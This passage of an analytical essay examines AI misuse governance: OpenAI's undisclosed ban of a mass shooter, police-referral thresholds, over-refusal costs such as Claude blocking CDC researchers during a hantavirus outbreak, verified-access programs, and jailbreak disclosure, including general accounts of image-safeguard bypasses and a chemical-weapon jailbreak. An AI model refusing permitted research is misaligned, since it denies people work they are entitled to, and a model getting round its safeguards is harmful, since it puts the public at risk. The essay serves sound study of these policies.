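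OpenAI had already banned her from ChatGPT. In June 2025 its automated system flagged her account over conversations that described scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. The company's reviewers then considered whether to tell the police. They decided that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold at the time, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", Seek Your Sounds reported.

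This is a different kind of failure from a jailbreak. OpenAI has not said that ChatGPT helped her plan the shooting, and the safeguard for detecting dangerous users did identify her. People questioned what the company did with that knowledge. It did not mention the account at a scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. It later gave information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

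Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. A company that bans someone without telling the police can therefore lose sight of what that person writes, or see it without knowing who wrote it, while the police remain unaware.

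O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it under its newer criteria. She said the work on those criteria took place several months before her letter, so OpenAI may have adopted some of them before the shooting without rechecking accounts it had already banned.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the assurance "cold comfort" for the families (CP24, 2026). He argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum standard. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). It is impossible to know whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting the following February. That would have depended on what the police found and what the law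 let them do.

### When a company calls the police

Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's stated rule in 2025 was that human reviewers would look at conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and that reviewers could report an imminent threat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still refers to an "imminent and credible risk". The main change is that reviewers can now identify such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and can consult experts in mental health and behavior about difficult cases.

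The change seems to have greatly increased referrals to the police. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and some employees wanted more while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it made more than 200 referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. If the older figure counted the same thing, the new rate was more than 25 times the old one.

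That is still very few compared with reports of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, and reviewers can usually recognize it from the content, whereas to assess a threat of violence they have to guess what someone will do.

More reporting also means more mistakes. Suppose 10 people in 100 million are planning a killing, and a company reports nine of them and one in every 100,000 of the others. The police would get about 1,000 false reports along with the nine true ones. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said one reason for restraint in reporting is that a visit from the police can be distressing. It hasn't said how many of its 200 referrals led the police to a real threat, so outsiders can't judge whether the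 new threshold is too low or still too high.

OpenAI announced further changes on October 30. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons and everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

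These are one company's rules, and it can change them again. In the United States, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. The requirement might have covered the poison and bioweapon answers, depending on how the government defined an incident. It might not cover a case like Van Rootselaar's, which concerned a person rather than a newly dangerous model.

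### Which cases become public

A company can publish only the misuse it detects on its own service, and it chooses which of those cases to describe. The number of published cases is therefore:

K = N × d × q

Here N is the true number of cases, d is the share the company detects, and q is the share of detected cases it publishes. Five published cases could come from 10 true cases, if the company detected half and published all of those, or from 5,000, if it detected 1% and published a tenth of those. If the company doubles its detection rate, the published number will tend to double even if misuse stays the same.

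The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Careless users are probably easier to detect, and striking cases are more likely to be published. The cases are therefore good evidence that such misuse can happen, but not of how often it does.

Some misuse leaves AI companies with little to examine. The virologists' platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account but could do nothing about the finished system, because it runs on local computers with a local model. Someone who uses an open-weight model from the start may never appear in any company's records.

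Most of the detailed cases here involve Claude, largely because Anthropic published them. The former Boko Haram members named the products of six companies, and products from a company that releases few case studies may be misused just as much. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's report covers activity disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in that activity, except for one case involving distillation. The models' stronger safeguards are a likely reason. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026 and had to withdraw it for more than two weeks that month, so malicious users had much less time with it than with the older models, and Anthropic had less time to catch them.

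## When refusals block legitimate work

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to block almost every biology question. These safeguards may have kept criminals away from the model, but they also kept biologists away. Anthropic later wrote that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users. The downside of over-refusal is hard to see, because when a scientist gives up on a question, there is no victim and usually no record.

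Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. The outbreak was evidently the one on a cruise ship that left Argentina on April 1, 2026. KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* (2026) reported 11 cases and three deaths among the ship's 147 passengers and crew by May 12. The CDC (2026) ended its response in the week of June 24.

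The Next Web doesn't say which Claude model was involved, what the researchers asked, or whether they found the answers elsewhere. It was probably an older model with narrower safeguards, since people could use Fable 5 for only about three days before the CDC finished. If so, even those narrower safeguards could stop government disease specialists in the middle of an outbreak. There is no report that the block delayed anyone's treatment.

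OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, apparently because they were worried about the same kind of mistake. The Decoder doesn't give the exact wording, so this could have been pressure to loosen the safeguards or a reminder that false alarms are errors too. In an undated help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

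### Who has complained

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch of Fable 5 drew a quick backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older Opus model. Public complaints by named biologists and chemists are harder to find, perhaps because they use chatbots less than programmers do, or because they switch to another tool instead of complaining.

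Security workers have been more vocal. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", while defenders had to make do with weaker reasoning. ArmorCode had just joined Anthropic's program for verified security professionals and was publicizing it, so Lambert had a commercial reason to stress the difference. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a milder experience in late May. Claude blocked a security researcher in the morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher for looser safeguards about three hours later. The newsletter judged the block "the right call".

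Scientists can lose a good deal when a model won't help them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, designed proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested the designs for 12 targets, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. A scientist who asks Fable 5.1 for the same help gets an answer from an Opus model instead.

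That substitute may not be much worse, however. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein-design test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. Anthropic ran Opus without safeguards, so an ordinary user might get worse results. If the gap is small, rerouting hinders scientists little, but it also protects the public less than the models' different names suggest.

### What the published numbers measure

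Researchers usually test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and report the share the model refuses. These prompts are good at exposing classifiers that react to a word like "virus" regardless of context, but the score depends heavily on how closely the prompts resemble dangerous ones. The stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna refused 83% of one such set, while Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These rates are hard to compare because both the systems and the prompts were very different.

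A low overall rate of mistaken refusals can hide a high rate for one profession. Suppose 1% of all questions are about biology, and all mistaken refusals are of biology questions. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the system wrongly refuses 5% of biology questions. A virologist who asks 40 questions a day would be wrongly refused twice a day on average, while most other users would never be.

Companies also publish percentage reductions, such as the 85% cut in Fable 5's biology handovers, but these are hard to interpret without the starting rate. If nearly every biology question triggered a handover at launch, and people kept asking the same mix of questions, about one in seven would still trigger one. Working biologists gained little from the change. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers, but those in biology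 and chemistry could still use only Opus-class models for their professional work.

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from the earlier ones. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% therefore combines the effects of a more permissive policy and a more accurate classifier.

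Running one model under two sets of safeguards gives a cleaner measure. On a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards apparently lowered the score by about five percentage points, even though an Opus model took over the tasks they interrupted. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. That gap is too small to mean much, since Anthropic had earlier estimated the test's standard error at around four points. Both comparisons depend on how many of the tasks touch on restricted subjects, and neither shows how much refusals hinder someone who works entirely on those subjects.

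### Choosing a threshold

Suppose people ask 10 million biology questions, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of the malicious questions and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 95 malicious questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in 530 blocked questions is malicious, although the classifier classifies more than 99% of all the questions correctly.

If the company lowers the score needed for a block, the classifier catches more malicious questions, but it also blocks a growing number of legitimate questions for each additional malicious one it catches. The error rates in this table are invented.

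| Setting | Malicious questions caught | Malicious questions missed | Legitimate questions blocked | Extra legitimate questions blocked for each extra malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 80 | 20 | 5,000 | 63 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 95 | 5 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 1 | 500,000 | 112,500 |

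Someone who only counted errors would choose the loose setting, or no classifier at all, since that would produce just 100 errors. This would be a mistake, because a wrongly blocked homework question and a correctly answered question about spreading a pathogen do very different amounts of harm. A better rule is to minimize the total cost:

T = mL + bk

Here m is the number of malicious questions missed, L is the average harm from each, b is the number of legitimate questions blocked, and k is the average harm from each block. L should include only harm that would not have happened anyway, so it is lower if the attacker could get the same answer from another chatbot.

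Suppose a mistaken block wastes $2 of somebody's time, and one missed question in a million leads to an attack. If the attack does $1 billion in damage, L is $1,000 and the loose setting costs the least. At $10 billion, L is $10,000 and the middle setting costs the least. If the attack is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, L is $1 million and the strict setting costs the least, at $2 million in total versus $5.1 million for the middle one. Because the best setting for the same classifier depends on the possible damage, a company could reasonably use a strict threshold for questions about pathogens and a loose one for questions about picking locks.

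The cost of a block matters just as much. If it averages $20 instead of $2, the middle setting becomes cheaper than the strict one even for the pandemic. A block that delays an outbreak investigation could cost far more than $20. Sending the question to a slightly weaker model may cost only a few cents, which is a good argument for rerouting questions instead of refusing them.

Nobody knows whether one missed question in a million leads to an attack, or one in a billion, so a company can't use the formula to decide where to set its threshold. The formula does show how two people can accept every error rate in the table and still want opposite settings, if one thinks chatbots give attackers little help and the other thinks a pandemic is a real possibility.

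### Refusing broadly, answering freely, or checking who asks

Anthropic defends broad refusal in biology by arguing that a mistake could be catastrophic. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, while a wrongly blocked scientist can wait or use another tool. Using a broad classifier also let Anthropic release the model to everyone else weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a precise one.

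The geneticist Kevin Esvelt thinks companies should restrict a wider range of biology to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. In the same article, Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

Legitimate research often needs the same knowledge that safeguards block. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic components of snake venom. If refusals slow such research, people may later die of diseases that someone could have treated, and nobody will trace their deaths to a classifier. The protection is also temporary if open-weight models catch up within months. And Anthropic's estimate of Fable 5's danger comes from its own assessments, while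 the best laboratory trial of novices, which used older models, found no clear benefit on the full set of tasks. Still, a delay of a few months has some value if vaccine makers and DNA suppliers use the time to prepare, and the novice trial is weak evidence about how much models could help trained scientists.

People who think chatbots should answer most dual-use questions can point to the table, where even the loose setting blocks more than 60 honest people for each malicious one. Much of the information is public, and a determined attacker can rephrase the question or switch chatbots, so refusals most reliably stop people who obey the rules. The argument is especially strong for cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, and many companies can install the fix within days.

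Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that can reach everyone in a few days. Even if many honest people ask, one pandemic could do more harm than a very large number of unnecessary refusals. The case for answering freely is therefore strong for finding software flaws and explaining how a disease spreads, but much weaker for tasks such as troubleshooting work on a dangerous virus. OpenAI's safe completions are a compromise between answering fully and refusing, but they leave out the operational detail that a working virologist often needs.

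Verified access could avoid much of this trade-off. In the strict setting, the classifier blocks 500,000 legitimate questions. If verified professionals ask 400,000 of them and the company lets those through, only 100,000 stay blocked, and the threshold for everyone else doesn't have to change. An employer's name and a record of published work are evidence that the wording of a question doesn't provide. But these checks establish who someone is more reliably than what that person intends, and they require the company to decide who qualifies for access.

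### How verified access works

If Claude keeps blocking a small penetration-testing firm's work, an administrator can apply for the whole firm under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), choosing one of three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply for it. The firm needs Red Team Access, which covers authorized penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organizations qualify for this tier, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

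Anthropic first checks that the firm and the applicant exist. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company Persona runs the identity checks, and Anthropic uses the data only to confirm who people are.

The firm then has to prove that it does the work it describes. It can do this by showing credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability or a recognized testing accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two or more testers with offensive security certifications, and provide something like a redacted test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks,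 controls its employees' devices and uses a login method that resists phishing.

Defense Access applicants should hear back within two days. Red Team Access decisions are supposed to take two weeks, but demand has slowed them. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting.

Approval unlocks the Mythos models and versions of Opus and Sonnet that interrupt security work less often. Once an administrator gives access to particular groups or workspaces, the firm's users can develop exploits that an ordinary customer couldn't. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that the classifiers may still block some permitted work. Approval at first covers only the firm's own systems. A company that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, and the clients may not use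 the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic monitors members by keeping records of their conversations. Some customers are already exempt from this and can remain so. The company is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work but gives Anthropic less information if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse.

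Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organization has more users than its tier allows, all of its workspaces on Anthropic's developer console lose access until it removes some users. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes an appeal form for people who think the company has wrongly banned them.

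### How the programs compare

OpenAI's closest equivalent in biology places more obligations on the customer. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations, and asks for proof of identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Permitted work includes developing vaccines, diagnostics and treatments, public health, and supervised teaching. The institution must have a way to report misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. It must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, also at its sole discretion, and the institution must cover certain costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse. The terms don't specify which refusals are lifted, but OpenAI's special access page describes more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, with weapons-related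 help still blocked.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a separate biology model in April for approved business customers in the United States. Since September 11, eligible organizations anywhere in the world have been able to apply. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure settings. Under a related program, OpenAI pays for selected developers and government partners to use the model to prepare for pandemics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

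Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, came later. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled only the first participants. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply. Members get a model whose biology safeguards suit professional research, while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic has published much less about the checks in this program than about those for security workers.

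In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic initially differed widely on who should get access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted. OpenAI faced similar risks but wanted to reach more defenders, and that month it added new tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply through their OpenAI representative, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. The highest tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model's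 successor.

Anthropic has since moved toward OpenAI's approach. It extended its Mythos partnership to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries and later opened its lowest verified tier to individuals.

| Program | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models for biology | Organizations | Help with approved biology research | Covers only the research in the application |
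| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide | A specialized biology model | Approved users in secure settings only |
| Anthropic, biology | Life science professionals and organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Other safeguards stay on |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (as of May 2026) | Individuals and companies | Looser limits on security work, and special models at the top | Higher tiers need more verification |
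| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Individuals for the lowest tier, organizations for all three | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser cyber safeguards | Serving clients needs a separate approval |

The biology programs require more from institutions, while the cybersecurity programs leave more room for individuals. This difference is reasonable because many good security researchers work alone and can point to vulnerabilities they have found, whereas hardly anyone works on dangerous pathogens outside an institution's laboratory.

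### Stolen logins and dishonest insiders

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can't use such keys at all. The seven-day rule alone would have forced the hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys to obtain at least five in succession, with a new risk of getting caught each time. But a thief who controls an approved employee's computer might not need a key, and the thief's activity would look like the employee's own.

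Insiders are harder to deal with because they already have legitimate access and don't need to steal it. *Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 proposal, adapts the rules against money laundering, which require banks to identify their customers and then keep monitoring their transactions. It argues that banks need both steps, because a customer may turn to crime after passing an identity check, and without that check the bank may not know whom to hold responsible. Under the proposal, research institutions would vouch for their scientists, since they already vet staff and review experiments for safety. The AI company would then screen the model's answers and look for suspicious patterns over time. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit NTI, also discusses controlled access to specialized biology software.

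Vouching works well against a lone dishonest employee whose colleagues would be horrified. It fails when the institution itself is hiding something, as in the Soviet program, where the employer would gladly have confirmed that everyone was doing defensive research. Continued monitoring helps more in that case, but only if the AI company can see the work, because a customer reviewing its own staff's conversations would catch a rogue employee but would not expose wrongdoing by the laboratory as a whole.

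### Small laboratories, foreign scientists and the choice of who gets in

Checks that large companies pass easily can exclude people doing legitimate work. A security firm in its first year, or with only one certified tester, may not qualify for Red Team Access, however skilled it is. An independent biologist can't apply to OpenAI's program for general models, and a community laboratory with no formal insider-risk officer would have to appoint one. AppSec Santa judged from Anthropic's early approvals that public work tied to a known organization counted most. That favors people with an established reputation, which a graduate student with a good idea may not have.

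An honest scientist can be ineligible for access to a model because of where the laboratory is. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for turning organizations down, including their legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible when an institution can't refuse its own government. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organizations in the United States, and GPT-Rosalind was too until September. The ship in the hantavirus outbreak had sailed from Argentina, where local specialists might have needed the same answers as the CDC.

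Excluded researchers also have an incentive to get access by other means, as the state-linked scientists banned by Anthropic did. A slow but fair way for scientists in more countries to get access would reduce that incentive. It would also make any remaining evasion more suspicious, since honest people would have less reason to hide.

Even people who pass identity verification give up some privacy. Anthropic may store a scan of a consumer's government ID, a photo or video, and a template of their face, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. A security researcher living under a hostile government might reasonably hesitate to provide these.

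The remaining objection is that private companies now decide who counts as a scientist. They write the criteria, judge the applications and can end a laboratory's access. A rejected laboratory can reapply or write to the same company, but neither program's terms offer an appeal to an independent body. The companies can reply that they carry much of the responsibility if their models help to start an epidemic, and that a supplier of dangerous chemicals also decides whom to sell to. That comparison holds better while there are several suppliers. As more research comes to depend on two or three companies' models, a refusal becomes more likely to stop a laboratory's work, as losing a license would.

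If research institutions vouched for their staff, the decision would be spread more widely, and a public licensing body could add published criteria and a right of appeal. The US government already helps review Anthropic's Specialized Access applications and helped design its biology program, which gives the decision some public authority in the United States. A virologist in Buenos Aires or Nairobi may instead see a foreign government helping to decide which questions a laboratory there can ask.

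## The rules for people who test safeguards and report failures

Programs that loosen safeguards for verified virologists don't help someone who wants to show that the ordinary safeguards fail. An outside tester has to make a chatbot produce something its developer forbids, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can then close the tester's account, as one company did to GAO's investigators, and in principle it can sue.

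*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. The paper withholds most of the details to protect them. In the case it does describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarized existing work. Replacing suspended accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars. A suspension may hurt academics more than that, because their other research often depends on the same account.

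Two US laws create most of the legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical protections on copyrighted material. Whether either law covers a jailbreak is unsettled. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI company suing a safety researcher. Their closest example is OpenAI's argument, in its lawsuit with The New York Times, that the newspaper had hacked OpenAI's products. But a graduate student without a lawyer might well avoid a project because of even a small chance of being sued.

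The risk of losing an account also affects which models people study. Longpre and colleagues say that Meta's Llama models were popular with testers partly because anyone can download the weights and attack them without an account. That helps explain why so many published success rates come from old Llama models and so few from the products most people use.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company wouldn't sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would also waive the terms of use that forbid such research. Under a "technical safe harbor", the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal when it did, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

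Researchers would also have to stay within the systems the policy covers, leave other people's data alone, promptly report what they found, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have sole power to decide who had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

Attackers could call themselves researchers, but the legal promise handles this fairly well because a court can look at what someone did afterward. A person who got weapon instructions and never reported the failure would have a hard time claiming protection. The promise also covers only lawsuits by the company, because a company can't excuse a crime. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could change it.

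Protecting accounts is harder because the company has to decide during the conversation. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and give them access through keys that the company can trace to the institution. This would help a professor much more than an unaffiliated hobbyist.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. CyberScoop reported that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy.

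### What companies will accept

A tester also needs somewhere to send a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 48 had policies that specifically mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection. This difference makes commercial sense because prompt injection usually hurts the company's own customer.

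The largest developers' rules vary too. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks, which it handles in private campaigns. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the routes open to testers that summer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in wider access.

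| Route | Who can use it | Payment | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A nondisclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on timing |
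| Google | Any user | None | No agreement, but only feedback buttons and a legal form |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No agreement, and no assured reply |

OpenAI (2026) offered the $50,000 in July, double its April offer for GPT-5.5. The nondisclosure agreements are sensibly meant to stop someone from posting a working bypass before the company blocks it, but they have no end date. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn the competitor. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks related to hacking explicitly allows such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the program's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government forced Fable 5 offline, and would like the company to treat weapons jailbreaks the same way.

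Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defenses can learn to block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Even if fixes do take as long as Google says, testers can't explain how a bypass works through a thumbs-down button.

A few outside evaluators can now examine internal systems that bounty hunters never see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the group's reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which let it remove confidential information and ask for delays. The companies chose these evaluators, and the arrangements don't help an outsider who finds a jailbreak independently.

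### From discovery to publication

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the company confirms and fixes it. The finder then checks the fix, and both sides publish. Chatbots complicate this because the same prompt can fail one time and work the next. A single screenshot shows that a bad output is possible but not that it is common. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports include how often the bad output appears.

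Checking a fix takes more attempts than one might expect. Suppose a tester repeats the old attack n times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures in a row, an attack could still work up to 14% of the time. A tester would need about 300 straight failures to support a claim like Anthropic's that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That result would cover only the attack the tester repeated, because changing a few words makes it a different test.

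Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, ran into that last problem in 2026. According to its account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, it began examining a popular joke prompt in early May and found that a slight change made ChatGPT generate disturbing violent and sexual images. Mindgard told OpenAI that month and got an automated reply. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*, which relays the BBC's reporting, says that OpenAI's first attempt to block the prompt was easy to get around. OpenAI took further measures after journalists asked about it. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported on June 19 that, according to the researchers, small changes could still defeat the new safeguards.

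The timing suggests that press attention sped up OpenAI's response, though OpenAI may have been working on a better fix since May. Mindgard couldn't know, because OpenAI had told it nothing. Mindgard also gains customers from such publicity, so its account of how easily it beat the fixes deserves some caution.

Mindgard had reported a related problem earlier in the year. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard found a way to make sexualized images of real people on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published on February 19, 22 days after the report instead of the customary 90. OpenAI said it had fixed that flaw as well, but the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked.

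Some testers get even less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the chatbot had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. He and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that they knew of a danger could help a victim prove negligence. This is a guess, and understaffing would produce the same result.

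One remedy is to have an independent body receive the reports. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws, warned the affected companies and arranged when to publish. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a system that sends a single report to everyone who needs it, including CERT/CC. Such a system would have suited Mindgard's finding, because the same prompt also produced harmful images on Grok. But at its launch in July, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

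### How much to publish

The argument for publishing a method in full comes from software, where openness has pushed companies to fix flaws and taught other programmers to avoid them. Full publication also lets other researchers repeat the attack, check the claimed success rate and build defenses. Longpre and colleagues warn that overly cautious researchers share findings only with personal contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce.

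A software patch usually closes the hole for everyone who installs it, but the fix for a jailbreak may block little more than one wording. In that case, the published method is still a good starting point for variants. It may also work on other companies' models, or on open-weight models that their developers can't update. Published research can also be read by people like Boko Haram's trainers, who taught fighters how to get past refusals.

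Keeping everything secret avoids this but removes most of the pressure on the company. It also leaves the public, including the company's customers, believing that a safeguard works when it doesn't. A tester who feels ignored may post the method anyway or sell it.

GAO and the BBC published their results without their methods. Readers learn that the safeguards failed, but they can't judge how hard the bypass was or how good the answers were, and the company can dispute both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping dangerous answers and full prompts confidential, while letting testers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it is fixed or a deadline passes. That seems about right for bypasses that produce help with mass-casualty weapons, provided that an independent body sees the full evidence, but it is hardly necessary for bypasses that only make a chatbot swear.

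### The dispute over Fable 5

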